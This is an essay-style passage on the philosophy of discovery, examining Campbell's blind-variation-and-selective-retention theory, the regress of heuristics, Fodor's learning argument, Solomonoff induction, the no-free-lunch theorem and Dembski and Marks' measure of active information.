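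Now suppose the test checks one position at a time. The searcher guesses 0 for the first position, changes it to 1 if 0 fails, and does the same for each remaining position. The searcher finds the whole string in twenty tests.

The information in an answer, measured in bits, is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability of getting that answer. In the all-or-nothing search, a "wrong" on the first try is almost certain, so it carries only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A "right" would carry 20 bits, but the chance of getting one on the first try is less than one in a million. On average, the first answer carries about 0.00002 bits. After 524,288 wrong answers, half of the strings have been ruled out, so those failures have together yielded one bit. If the next try succeeds, that answer supplies the other 19.

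When the search tests one position at a time, each answer has two equally likely outcomes, so it provides one bit. Both searches end with the same 20 bits, but the position-by-position search provides them one at a time, so the searcher can keep each bit and build on it.

The 20 bits come from the hidden string through the test, and neither the generator nor the person who wrote the test needs to have known them. If a colleague typed in the string, the colleague supplied the bits and the search only recovered them, but nobody supplied them if the string records how 20 compounds react with an enzyme. A multiplication test, like a proof checker, adds no bits from outside.

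### Three senses of "blind"

Campbell called the variation in his procedure *blind*, and the word has caused a good deal of confusion. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three things that it might mean:

- Variation is *random* if every candidate is equally likely.
- It is *undirected* if the factors that decide whether a candidate succeeds have no influence on its chance of appearing.
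- It is *unjustified* if whoever produces a candidate does not know in advance whether it will prove worthwhile.

Genetic mutation is undirected, meaning that a mutation does not become more likely because the organism would benefit from it. But mutation is not uniformly random, since some parts of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light can raise the rate.

Unjustified variation is a much weaker requirement than undirected variation. A doctor who suspects a disease because of the patient's symptoms is making a directed guess, since the symptoms make a correct diagnosis more likely to come to mind. The guess is still unjustified if the doctor can't yet tell whether it is right. Kronfeldner describes this as a difference in the degree of *coupling* between what produces candidates and what selects them. Undirected variation rules out any coupling, while unjustified variation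 rules out only complete coupling, which would make selection unnecessary.

An orderly sweep through the 20-bit strings, from twenty zeros to twenty ones, isn't random, because each candidate is predictable from the one before. It is still undirected, because the order would be the same whatever the hidden string was, and it is also unjustified. Campbell counted systematic searches as blind, and *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) lists them among the procedures that produce blind variations. Drawing strings at random, with repeats allowed, would take about 1,048,576 tries on average, twice as many as the sweep.

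Heylighen and Turchin use "blind" to mean that all possible choices are equally probable. They argue that the success of evolutionary theory shows that blindness is sufficient for evolution, but not that it is necessary. If "blind" means random, they are clearly right that a search need not be blind. Campbell was partly responsible for this reading, because he once wrote that specific correct trials are no more likely than specific incorrect ones. Kronfeldner calls the remark misleading and notes that Campbell elsewhere distinguished blindness from randomness and later explained "blind" as "unjustified".

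In the position-by-position search, the guess at each new position is undirected, but by the tenth step the string as a whole is directed, because nine of its bits were kept for passing the test. Borwein and Plouffe's search for a pi formula was directed from the start, since they chose their template because it might work. It was still unjustified, because they didn't know whether any numbers would fit.

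Only the weakest sense covers all these cases, so it seems best to use "blind" to mean "without knowing in advance which candidates will succeed" and to use "undirected" or "random" for stricter claims. But this brings Campbell's thesis close to a truism. He argued that a step guided by foresight only uses knowledge already in hand, so where there is a real gain, the successful trials must have been "as blind as those which failed". *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of Cziko's book, concedes that a claim of this sort may be true by definition.

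Cziko finds in Campbell's work the testable prediction that wherever a system comes to fit its surroundings better, close study will uncover mechanisms of variation, selection and retention. Darwin could argue convincingly only for selection, since he didn't know how organisms vary genetically or how they pass on their traits. Biologists later found those mechanisms, and immunologists found all three mechanisms in the production of antibodies. This version of the thesis is a substantial claim about the world, and it doesn't depend on the strictest meaning of "blind".

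### Simonton's measures

Simonton, a psychologist who has defended Campbell's theory since the 1980s, tries to put numbers on blindness. He describes an idea in one person's mind by three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the initial probability that the person produces the idea. It is 1 if the idea comes to mind at once.
- *u* is how useful the idea finally proves to be, for instance the proportion of the requirements that it meets.
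- *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. It is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge.

An idea's *sightedness* is s = puv, and its *creativity* is c = (1 − p)u(1 − v). The closer v is to 0, the more blind the idea is.

In Simonton's main example, an unlikely idea turns out to be very useful, and the person had an informed hunch that it would. With p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5,

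s = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045

c = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

If the person had known nothing about the idea's merits, v would be 0 and creativity would rise to 0.81. If they had known everything, creativity would fall to 0. When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, p = u = v = 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0.

These formulas help separate ideas that people easily confuse. A lucky guess and an expert's routine answer may both come to mind immediately and both work, differing only in v. But the formulas can't show that creativity requires blindness, because the factor (1 − v) makes blindness part of the definition. Simonton acknowledges that this can make the theory seem tautological, but he argues that it still has testable implications.

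A high score for c doesn't imply much ingenuity either. When a mechanical sweep reaches the right 20-bit string, p and v are both close to 0 and u is 1, so c is almost 1, the highest possible score. Simonton intended the measure for people, but it seems to capture how unexpected a success was to whoever was searching.

### Poor tests and large spaces

Guessing and testing keeps whatever passes the test, whether or not it is true. If a faulty test for the hidden string compares only the first 12 of the 20 positions, 256 strings will pass. A search that stops at the first of these has a 1 in 256 chance of having found the right one. Further guessing doesn't help, because the test accepts all 256.

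Campbell noticed that a model of variation, selection and reproduction fitted his relatives' Appalachian churches as well as it fitted science. Languages also vary and spread, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and he thought Romanian would work just as well there with a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork. In science too, he wrote, many of the pressures that determine what people publish, teach and believe are irrelevant to truth or work against it. So a theory's survival is evidence for it only if its truth helped it survive.

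The procedure also scales badly when the generator has no useful bias. At a million tries per second, the all-or-nothing search for a 20-bit string takes about half a second on average. For a 100-bit string it would take about 20 quadrillion years, more than a million times the age of the universe. If the test checks one position at a time, the longer string needs only 100 tries.

Many problems don't offer that kind of partial credit. Someone who tries to divide Jevons's number by 89,680 gets no sign that the next number is a factor. Partial credit can also be misleading. Köhler put food behind a barrier that animals could get round only by first moving away from the food. An animal that kept only the moves that brought it closer would end up stuck against the bars. Köhler's chickens succeeded only when their frantic running happened to take them somewhere they could see the way round.

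When the test gives no such help, success in a very large space of possible guesses depends on the generator's bias toward some guesses over others. Campbell held that any helpful bias must have come from earlier blind trials, but Kronfeldner denies that this would make the later guesses blind.

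## If a generator guesses well, where did its skill come from?

People who lose their keys rarely search at random. Someone might check a coat pocket first, following the rule of thumb that the keys are usually there. Stein and Lipton (1989) use this example in *Where Guesses Come From* to ask what lies behind such a rule. The coat-pocket rule rests on a broader one, that a lost thing is probably somewhere its owner often leaves it, and the broader rule rests on the assumption that the past is a guide to the future. Each explanation relies on another rule that also needs explaining.

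A *heuristic* is a rule or habit that narrows which conjectures a generator produces. The *regress of generators* is the series of questions about where each good bias came from.

### The argument in steps

Campbell and his successors gave an answer to the regress, though they scattered it over several papers. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Some generators regularly produce successful conjectures far more often than chance would allow.
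2. Luck cannot explain success this regular.
3. The only other explanations are guidance and selection.
4. Guidance takes knowledge of what will succeed, and that knowledge then needs an explanation of its own.
5. Selection takes no such knowledge, only varied candidates and a test.
6. So the generator owes its helpful bias to earlier selection, even if an earlier generator with a helpful bias supplied the candidates.
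7. The chain of earlier generators does not go back forever.
8. So the chain began with guesses made without foresight.

Bickhard and Campbell, the source of lines 2 and 3, allow that a process might meet a requirement without selection, through luck, through guidance along the way, or because someone aimed it correctly beforehand. But aiming is just early guidance, and guidance itself results from either luck or earlier selection. Luck is an acceptable explanation for a single event, such as a tornado flattening every house on a street but one, but rarely for something that keeps happening.

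Line 4 is an old complaint about explanations that appeal to a mind. Stein and Lipton, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, point out that explaining the design in nature by the same design in God's mind uses the pattern to explain itself. They consider this kind of explanation shallow, though not worthless. In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Cziko makes a similar complaint about a theory of evolution that came before Darwin's. The theory avoided miracles but relied on "smart" processes without explaining what made them smart. Saying that a chemist guessed well because she had a feel for the answer likewise leaves her skill unexplained.

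The historian of technology Ed Constant, writing in Evolution and Cognition, argues for the last step by reductio. If genuinely new knowledge arrived with no blind step anywhere, it would have to come from supernatural revelation or from foresight, and foresight, as Campbell had argued, only uses knowledge already in hand. Constant thinks critics wrongly treated "blind" as the opposite of "rational". He reads Campbell as requiring only some blindness at some level, usually a very low one.

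Line 2 rules out luck as an explanation, but the argument can still end with blind guesses that succeed by luck, because they need much less of it. One success among a million blind guesses is unremarkable, and selection can keep it, but a generator that is right half the time with no source of skill would have to be lucky over and over.

(Some people accept most of these steps but think that the chain ends in a designer. That depends on whether a successful search must receive its information in advance.)

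### Campbell's nested levels

In 1960 Campbell made three claims, which the article in Evolution and Cognition repeats. First, blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to every genuine increase in knowledge. Second, the many shortcuts around this slow process contain "wisdom about the environment" that organisms first gained through that process. Third, each shortcut also involves some blind variation and selection of its own, which takes the place of moving about in the world or of living and dying.

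He called the inner test in a shortcut a *vicarious selector*, because it stands in for a trial in the world. The test is itself learned or evolved. A liking for sweet things is a simple example. An animal that has it doesn't need to learn by trial and error which foods provide energy, because in earlier generations the animals that liked sugary food tended to leave more offspring. Such a test can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

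Pleasure and pain work in roughly this way in all trial-and-error learning. The animal repeats what feels good, and on the whole this keeps the behaviour that natural selection would have kept, with much less harm. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, an organism that has retained some knowledge can use it to check new trials before trying them in the environment. That knowledge can itself vary and undergo selection, so the tests form a *nested hierarchy*.

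Campbell's fullest list, from 1974, has ten levels. It starts with organisms that solve problems without memory, such as the paramecium, and goes on through habit, instinct, sight and imagination to language, culture and science. Genetic variation and selection underlie all of them. A walker who could only move and bump into things would learn about a ditch by falling in. A walker with a cane can find the ditch by tapping, and one who can see can spot it from fifty metres away. Someone who remembers the ditch can plan a route round it at home, which is why *The Development and Functioning of Thought* calls thinking "substitute trial and error". Someone who has only heard about the ditch can avoid it too.

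Support for Campbell's account varies greatly with the level at which it is applied. Bickhard and Campbell report near-complete agreement among biologists about genes and among immunologists about antibodies, less agreement about learning without vision, and none about creative thought. They found even less support for treating vision as a selection process. Sonar and radar fit the account well, because the device sends out pulses regardless of what is there and only some of them come back. It is much harder to say what the trials would be in vision. Campbell's claim that shortcuts have a history of selection looks much safer than his claim that each one contains blind trials now.

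A retained bias also contains more than knowledge. Campbell's example was the killer whale, which is more closely related to bears than to sharks but is shaped like a shark, because the same laws of hydrodynamics helped to select both bodies. But the two animals evolved from different ancestors, and their bodies reflect that too. By the same reasoning, a generator's bias will reflect the problems its predecessors happened to face and the materials they had, as well as the truth about the world.

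### Peirce, Nickles and an instinct for guessing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed the puzzle in line 1 long before Campbell. In lectures in 1903 he remarked that a physicist could think up trillions of hypotheses to explain a surprising result, yet usually gets close to the right one within about a dozen guesses. He concluded that people have an instinct for guessing, which evolved as other instincts did. A newly hatched chick pecks at a grain without first working through every possible theory of what to do. Peirce thought the human instinct was wrong more often than right, but right far more often than it would be by chance.

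To find one hypothesis among a trillion in a dozen guesses on average, a physicist would have to start from a shortlist of about 24. An explanation of that skill has to account for how all but about one in every 40 billion hypotheses were ruled out before the guessing began. According to Stein and Lipton, the philosopher Peter Skagestad attributes to Peirce the view that innate heuristics set the range of the guesses, and that guesses vary at random within that range.

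Natural selection can plausibly explain an instinct about falling stones, edible plants and other people's intentions. It is less clear why such an instinct would help with atoms. Either atoms are enough like stones for the old bias to carry over, or physicists learned most of their bias from earlier physicists. Campbell saw a related limit. One can reasonably argue that natural selection would not have left people with eyes that regularly mislead them, but not that it ruled out untrustworthy colleagues. He thought that where scientists can trust one another, it is because of fragile social arrangements and not innate honesty.

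The regress argument also suggests an answer to Meno's dilemma. The dilemma covers a searcher who already has the answer and one who has nothing, but it leaves out a searcher who has a bias from earlier searches and doesn't yet know what this one will find. The philosopher Thomas Nickles took up the Meno problem in a 2003 chapter on evolutionary models of innovation. Kronfeldner reports that he called human creativity "serial evolution". People try one idea at a time rather than breeding many rival ideas at once. If an idea fails, they try another or go back to one they had rejected.

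### Hidden chaos

Stein and Lipton wanted to defend Campbell against the most obvious objection, that scientists' guesses do not look blind. They note that an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about something like asteroids, not an unrelated subject.

Part of their reply is that guesses can look more guided than they were, because nobody sees the failures. They call this *hidden chaos* and illustrate it with a confidence trick that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the *touting pyramid*. Suppose a con man who knows nothing about sport has the addresses of 1,024 gamblers. He tells half of them that a certain team will win this week and the other half that it will lose. The next week he writes only to the 512 who got the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks one gambler is left, who has seen ten correct predictions in a row and might well pay for the eleventh.

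Someone who meets a scientist with a finished theory may be in the position of that last gambler. Stein and Lipton suggest three ways the failures could go unseen. The scientist may have tried many ideas unconsciously and become aware of only one. She may have considered the others consciously and forgotten them. Or she may have found the theory by accident and then made up respectable reasons to give her peers.

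The trick shows how selection can create an impressive record, but the eleventh prediction still has a 50% chance of being right, like all the others. This matters for the regress because line 1 is about generators that keep succeeding, and the con man doesn't have one.

The same procedure can also produce real skill. Suppose 1,024 tipsters each follow a different rule, and one rule always predicts correctly while the others do no better than a coin. After ten weeks the good rule has a perfect record, and so, on average, does one of the bad ones. Ten more weeks will almost certainly eliminate the bad one. The surviving tipster's next prediction is worth paying for, because the connection between the rule and the results has stayed the same. Where there is no such connection, as with a fair coin, selection will never produce a skilled guesser, however long it runs.

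### Heuristics and the half-wing

Hidden chaos alone cannot explain good guesses, as Stein and Lipton acknowledge. They think it "wild to suppose" that Kepler got his laws of planetary motion from a single hidden burst of random ideas. They compare this with a wing evolving all at once. A wing depends on many genes, and the chance that all the right mutations occur together is practically zero.

Biologists answer that the parts evolved earlier and served other functions. Half a wing is no use for flying, but Stein and Lipton suggest that it might have helped an animal trap insects. Cziko prefers the theory that early wings helped with warming and cooling. This is usually called *preadaptation*, but Stephen Jay Gould disliked the term because it implies foresight, and proposed "exaptation" instead.

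On Stein and Lipton's account, heuristics are the half-wings of thought. People kept them because they helped with earlier problems, and they bring later conjectures within reach. They discuss three sorts:

- Abstract rules apply in many fields. For example, a conjecture should be testable, and it should be a possible answer to the problem at hand.
- Concrete rules belong to one field and tie a new conjecture to its existing theories. The simplest is to change the old theory as little as the data allow.
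- Exemplars are solved problems that scientists use as models for new ones. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

A half-wing makes a wing possible, but it also makes it very unlikely that an arm will ever grow in the same place. Skagestad thought the comparison between preadaptations and heuristics broke down, because a preadaptation makes further adaptation more likely, whereas a heuristic can leave a scientist in a rut. Stein and Lipton reply that both open some paths and close others, and that animals with the wrong preadaptations go extinct. This seems right, and it means that a bias can have an excellent record and still be a handicap on the next problem.

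### Where the heuristics stop

Suppose a scientist reaches a conjecture with the help of a heuristic, H1. If H1 is not innate, she either guessed it blindly and kept it because it worked, or found it with the help of another heuristic, H2. The same two possibilities apply to H2 and to any heuristic that led to it. Stein and Lipton conclude that this series must end, and that every heuristic that is not innate must trace back to a blind guess.

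The exception for innate heuristics is important to them. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with principles that limit which languages they can learn. If so, these principles guide a child's guesses about grammar from the start. Many defenders of Campbell reply that the principles themselves came from blind mutation and natural selection, so the whole process was blind after all.

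Stein and Lipton refuse to use this answer. They ask the reader to imagine creatures whose beliefs are all innate, and who never guess, test anything or change their minds. Because these creatures evolved, their thinking would still count as a case of blind variation and selection under this answer. But their ideas never develop, so a theory of how ideas develop that is true even of them amounts only to the claim that Darwin was right about biology, and we learn nothing about ideas from it.

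So they limit the thesis to heuristics that people acquire, and must then show that there are many of these. They argue that innate beliefs and observations leave open far more conjectures than scientists ever consider, so something else must be ruling most of them out. Many heuristics also belong to a single discipline and change much faster than genes do. Their most striking case is from Kuhn. When a science is in crisis, its old exemplars have stopped working, so the search for new ones must be largely unguided. Textbooks later present the earlier research as if it had followed from the new exemplars, which hides how the search went.

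These arguments make a strong case that many heuristics are acquired, but are less convincing about how people acquired them. Physicists in a crisis still have their mathematics, instruments and sense of what a good theory looks like, so their search can be "largely unguided" without being blind.

Whether Stein and Lipton were right to turn down help from biology depends on the question. They were defending an analogy between the growth of ideas and the evolution of species, and the quick answer, "natural selection", is useless for that purpose. But someone who asks where a generator's skill came from wants the whole history, including the genetic part. Natural selection is then a good and nontrivial answer about an innate ability, though it doesn't show that any particular thought involved trial and error. Part of the history may also lie outside people's heads, in published tables, instruments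 and perhaps language models.

### Kekulé and the giraffe

In Kronfeldner's view, Stein and Lipton made a simple but central error. Her example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him produce the idea and then judge it, so production and selection were partly coupled.

Stein and Lipton claimed that their account did not need coupling. They argued that data shape a scientist's heuristics, which then restrict later guesses, much as past environments shape a half-wing that restricts later evolution. Kronfeldner replies that this confuses past constraint with present influence. A tree whose leaves giraffes eat helps select giraffes, but it is not a product of earlier selection among giraffes, and it does not make useful mutations more likely. A scientist's knowledge is both a product of earlier selection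 among ideas and part of the test that the next idea faces, and nothing in standard biology corresponds to that.

Kronfeldner seems to be right about this, and the analogy with mutation is weaker than Stein and Lipton thought. But the objection applies to something extra that people infer from line 6, that if a bias came from earlier selection, the guess it now produces must be blind. That inference is not one of the eight lines, and the argument does not need it. Kronfeldner even accepts that earlier rounds of selection explain why the knowledge is there. In Kekulé's case, past selection explains how he came to have his knowledge, and coupling explains how that knowledge led to a good guess.

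Kekulé's mind may still have shuffled ideas blindly, below the level of awareness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that he made his own discoveries this way, and Simonton later defended the idea. If they were right, individual people would make the blind guesses that Stein and Lipton need for line 8. Kronfeldner finds the evidence poor. If unconscious trial and error produced insights, more time away from a problem should make them more likely. But in experiments by the psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues, people who took a longer break were no more likely to have a sudden insight. They did better if they had got stuck beforehand and then came across a chance clue during the break.

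Simonton's evidence is that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed stays about the same throughout a career, however much the person learns. We would expect this from blind shuffling, but Kronfeldner notes that combining data from many different situations can produce the same random-looking pattern. None of this rules out hidden shuffling. The chance clues in Seifert's experiments were also unforeseen, even though they came from outside the person's head.

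### Gabora on biased variation

Gabora (2013), a psychologist who studies creativity, thinks Campbell's theory is the wrong framework for it. One of her reasons is that the more biased the variation is, the less selection can explain. This challenges line 5, which attributes fit to selection.

If a generator always gets 15 bits of the hidden 20-bit string right, only 32 strings are left, and the test supplies the last 5 bits. The generator's bias then supplied three quarters of this particular answer, as Gabora would predict. But that doesn't explain how the generator came to be right about the 15 bits, and earlier selection is still the only explanation on offer. To block line 6 as well, a critic would need a source of good bias other than selection, luck or somebody's existing knowledge.

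Gabora's other argument is that Picasso made his sketches for *Guernica* one after another, and each sketch affected the criteria he used to judge the next. So they were not like a generation of animals, from which the environment picks the fittest.

It is not much of a problem that they came one at a time. The position-by-position search for the 20 bits has only one current string at any point, and selection works very well there. Biologists have a similar worry, since most of them define natural selection in terms of populations. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) asks what it could mean to select from "a set of one". It aims to explain adaptation in systems such as Pando, an enormous colony of aspen stems that share one root system, without appealing to design or to wildly improbable events.

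The changing criteria are more of a problem, because one of Campbell's own conditions was a consistent process of selection. If every sketch alters the standard, there may be no fixed standard for the finished painting to fit, and then line 1 of the argument has nothing to apply to. That looks like a limit on the theory for some kinds of art. It matters much less for enzymes and factors, where a failed guess doesn't change what counts as a right one.

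### Is it true by definition?

Kronfeldner's charge of triviality is aimed at line 4 and at the word "foresight" in line 8. If a blind guess is just one whose success nobody knew of in advance, then hardly anyone could disagree that new ideas are blind. The claim rules out a godlike creator who knows all the answers, and it rules out a mind that passively copies its theories from observation. Otherwise it is compatible with every mechanism that psychologists have proposed, so it explains none of them. (Kronfeldner points out a funny consequence, which is that a perfect being could not be creative.)

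This criticism is hard to answer when it is aimed at a theory of creative thinking. Simonton partly conceded it in 2005, when he dropped the explicitly Darwinian version of his theory, though he later returned to Campbell's terms. The regress argument, however, is about the origin of good biases. It rules out any explanation that stops at "genius" or "intuition" as though these needed no history.

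The stronger objection is that the whole thesis is true by definition. Cziko answers it in *Universal Selection Theory* with a point from a 1983 paper by Gamble. We can easily imagine a world where people gain knowledge by prayer or by meditating until they are omniscient, and many British and American philosophers believed that the mind simply absorbs associations from experience. Since these views could have been true, Campbell's thesis that all knowledge comes from blind variation and selection is a claim about the actual world. It could turn out to be wrong at line 3 of the argument, the claim that there are no further options.

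This is a good answer, but one of Cziko's own examples shows how hard it would be to prove the thesis wrong. In 1988 the molecular biologist John Cairns and two colleagues gave *E. coli* bacteria a sugar that they couldn't digest. The bacteria seemed to produce the mutations they needed more often than useless ones. Donald MacPhee and colleagues later found evidence that the stress had only raised the overall mutation rate, so the mutations were still blind. But Cziko adds that even if Cairns had been right, the bacteria's ability would itself need explaining, and earlier blind variation and selection would be the leading candidate.

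So refuting the claim about these mutations would not have refuted the claim about their history, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would. *The Principle of Blind Variation* openly *postulates* that earlier blind variation and selection can explain every case of variation that isn't blind. That makes the claim closer to a prediction about what research will find than to a definition. The prediction has held for genes and antibodies, but it is still open for most of human thought.

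### The historical claim and the local claim

Campbell believed both a *historical claim*, that all useful bias originally came from selection, and a *local claim*, that a particular guess was blind when it was made. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames the half-century of deadlock over Campbell's theory on both sides' failure to define creativity and blindness. Another cause may be that defenders often gave evidence for the historical claim when critics were attacking the local one.

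The local claim is false as a general rule, at least if "blind" means that whatever decides success had no influence on the guess. Kekulé's ring and the search of the coat pocket are counterexamples. Cziko also abandons the claim. A locksmith can put a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves on it, and file the key to fit, without trying a range of different keys. Copying a program onto a second computer gives that computer a new ability without trial and error. Cziko says that Campbell goes too far if he means that every such process must work by selection now. In the weakest sense of "blind", the local claim is true of nearly every real guess but is not very informative.

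The historical claim survives in a weaker form. The word "all" is too strong because some helpful bias may come from physics or luck. Chemistry makes some molecules form much more easily than others, and Stein and Lipton note that certain chemical structures had to exist before biological evolution could begin. A safer claim is that any bias too helpful to be luck has selection somewhere in its history.

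The other change is in the purpose of the selection. Our ancestors did not survive because they were good at organic chemistry. A bias that people kept for one purpose may work for another if the two have something in common, but past selection does not guarantee that they do, and only a test on the new problem can show whether they do.

Even in this form, the historical claim does not support the idea that a generator only returns what it received. Kekulé got much of his bias from the chemists who taught him, but none of them could have told him that benzene was a ring.

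## Must a successful search be given its information in advance?

Kekulé already had the ideas of atoms and bonds, and without them he could not have guessed that benzene was a ring. Some people think every discovery is like this, and that whatever a learner finds must in some sense have been there from the start. One argument for this view concerns what a learner can express. Two others, from the mathematics of search, concern how a searcher can do better than chance.

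### Fodor's argument

Suppose a psychologist shows someone coloured shapes and says which of them are "mivs". After a few examples the person guesses that mivs are red squares, and further examples bear this out. In the 1970s the American philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a surprising conclusion from cases like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it covers and test it against examples.
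2. Nobody can test a hypothesis that they cannot express.
3. So anyone who learns what a miv is could already express "red and square".
4. So learning never lets anyone express something that they could not express before.

Fodor concluded that a great many concepts must be innate. Applied to machines, his argument would mean that a program can only choose among hypotheses its designers made available.

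People may learn some concepts in other ways, so line 1 is open to doubt. But even if the argument is sound, it shows very little about knowledge, because before seeing any examples the person could also express "red or square" and "red but not square", and did not know which was right.

A learner also needs little advance information to be able to express the answer. A programming language with a few dozen instructions can express every computable hypothesis, so a designer who provides one hardly restricts the learner.

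The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed in the early 1960s how a learner could use such a language to predict, for example, a sequence of zeros and ones. The learner gives every program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. (The programs use a code that keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) These starting weights are called *Solomonoff's prior*. At each step, the learner discards the programs that have got the sequence wrong so far, then predicts the digit with the greater total weight among the remaining programs.

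The learner cannot make many mistakes. A wrong prediction means that at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong digit, and the learner now discards that weight. After m mistakes, the total weight is at most 2⁻ᵐ. But if a program of L bits generates the sequence, the learner never discards it, so the total never falls below 2⁻ᴸ and m cannot exceed L. If the shortest program for the sequence is 200 bits long (its Kolmogorov complexity is 200), the learner makes at most 200 mistakes, however long the sequence runs, without being told which program is right.

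No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether another program will ever produce its next digit. A more interesting objection is that programmers can put their knowledge into the prior. A hypothesis's weight depends on its length in the chosen programming language, and a designer who already suspects the rule can add a three-bit instruction for it. A hypothesis that used to take 200 bits then takes three, and the learner will look brilliant because of what its designer already suspected.

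This is true but incomplete. If a translator from one language to the other takes c bits, switching languages changes the limit on mistakes by at most c. That hardly matters over a million digits, but it can determine the result over twenty. Still, a designer can rig the language only in favour of an answer they know or have guessed. Someone who picks an ordinary programming language before seeing the problem has supplied only a mild preference for simple rules.

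That preference is still an assumption about the world, and there is a theorem about what happens to a searcher who makes none.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. It concerns a finite set of places to look, each with one of a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to every place. A search algorithm looks in one place at a time, may use everything it has seen to choose the next place, and never looks in the same place twice. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m and any sequence of m scores d,

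Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where P is the probability that the algorithm sees the scores d, and each sum runs over every possible function f. So if all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given run of scores, and none is better than any other at finding high ones.

In a simple example, three boxes stand in a row. Each is either empty or holds a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ann opens the left box and then the middle one, while Bob opens the left box and then the right one. Each fails only if both of the boxes they open are empty, which happens in two of the eight arrangements, so each finds a coin in the other six.

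A cleverer plan would do no better. Once the left box turns out to be empty, four arrangements remain, and the middle and right boxes each hold a coin in two of them. The searcher therefore learns nothing about the unopened boxes from those already opened.

Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to match, so that the contents change at most once along the row. This rules out two arrangements, the one with a coin only in the middle and the one with coins only at the ends. Of the six that remain, Ann succeeds in four and Bob in five. Bob does better because a box next to an empty one is now less likely to hold a coin.

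The theorem averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern. With 1,000 boxes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. Someone who met problems drawn evenly from that collection would face noise almost every time, and experience would be useless. The theorem doesn't imply that real problems are distributed that way. It establishes that an algorithm must suit the problems it meets to beat chance, but leaves open how the algorithm came to suit them.

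### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, tried to measure how well a search suits its problem. Both support intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Their measure does not depend on this view, although they rely on the view when they use the measure.

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare a search with blind guessing. Let p be the chance that blind guessing finds the target and q the chance that the actual search does. Then

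- the *endogenous information*, −log₂ p, measures how hard the problem is for a blind guesser;
- the *exogenous information*, −log₂ q, measures how hard it still is for the actual search;
- the *active information*, log₂(q/p), is the difference between them.

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, which gives 13.6 bits of endogenous information. Someone who is told that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, which gives 8.6 bits of exogenous information. The active information is the difference, 5 bits. If the tip is false, a guesser who relies on it will never open the lock, and the active information is minus infinity.

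Dembski and Marks also apply the measure to a famous program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. Its target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters if spaces count. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, there are 27²⁸ strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. The endogenous information is therefore

28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 28 × 4.755 ≈ 133 bits

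Dawkins's program started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target, and repeated the process. Dembski and Marks analyse a simpler version that locks each correct letter in place and redraws the others. The chance that it has found the whole phrase after Q rounds is (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸, or about 52% after 100 rounds. A hundred blind guesses would have a chance of about 8 in 10³⁹. The active information is about 126 bits, nearly all the information the search needed.

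It isn't hard to see where those bits came from. The scoring rule compares each string with the target, so the phrase is sitting in the program. A searcher who could see which letters were right could simply try 28 As, then 28 Bs and so on, and would never need more than 26 tries. (Joe Felsenstein, an evolutionary geneticist, points out in *Dembski's argument in Chicago* that Dawkins meant the program only as a teaching example. Its purpose was to show how different repeated selection is from random search.)

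The name "active information" can mislead, because a search can have active information without any information being supplied to it. Dembski and Marks note that if the baseline is a single guess, making 1,024 blind guesses adds about 10 bits. The Weasel calculation gave both searches a hundred tries to avoid counting extra guesses in this way.

### The search for a search

If a good search has active information, the next question is how anyone came to have that search. Dembski's *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012) illustrates the problem with a die. The target is item 6 out of six items, so a roll of the die finds it with probability 1/6. A machine that delivers item 6 half the time, and each other item a tenth of the time, would be a big improvement. But there are five similar machines, each favouring a different one of the other items, so someone who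 picks a machine blindly has only a 1/6 chance of getting the right one.

Dembski multiplies 1/6 by 1/2 and concludes that the chance of success has fallen to 1/12. This leaves out the other five machines, which each deliver item 6 a tenth of the time and so add 5/6 × 1/10, or another 1/12. The total is 1/6, the same as with the die, so picking a machine at random doesn't change the chance of success.

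The general result follows from Markov's inequality, a simple fact about averages. Suppose a fraction r of the searches in some collection each succeed with probability q or more. Those searches alone contribute at least r × q to the collection's average success rate, so r × q cannot be more than that average. Now assume that the average equals p, the success rate of blind guessing. Then

r ≤ p/q

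If blind guessing succeeds one time in 1,000, at most one search in 500 can succeed half the time. If p is the probability that blind guessing succeeds and q is the probability that the better search does, finding that search by a blind draw takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of information. This quantity is the search's active information, which measures its advantage over blind guessing.

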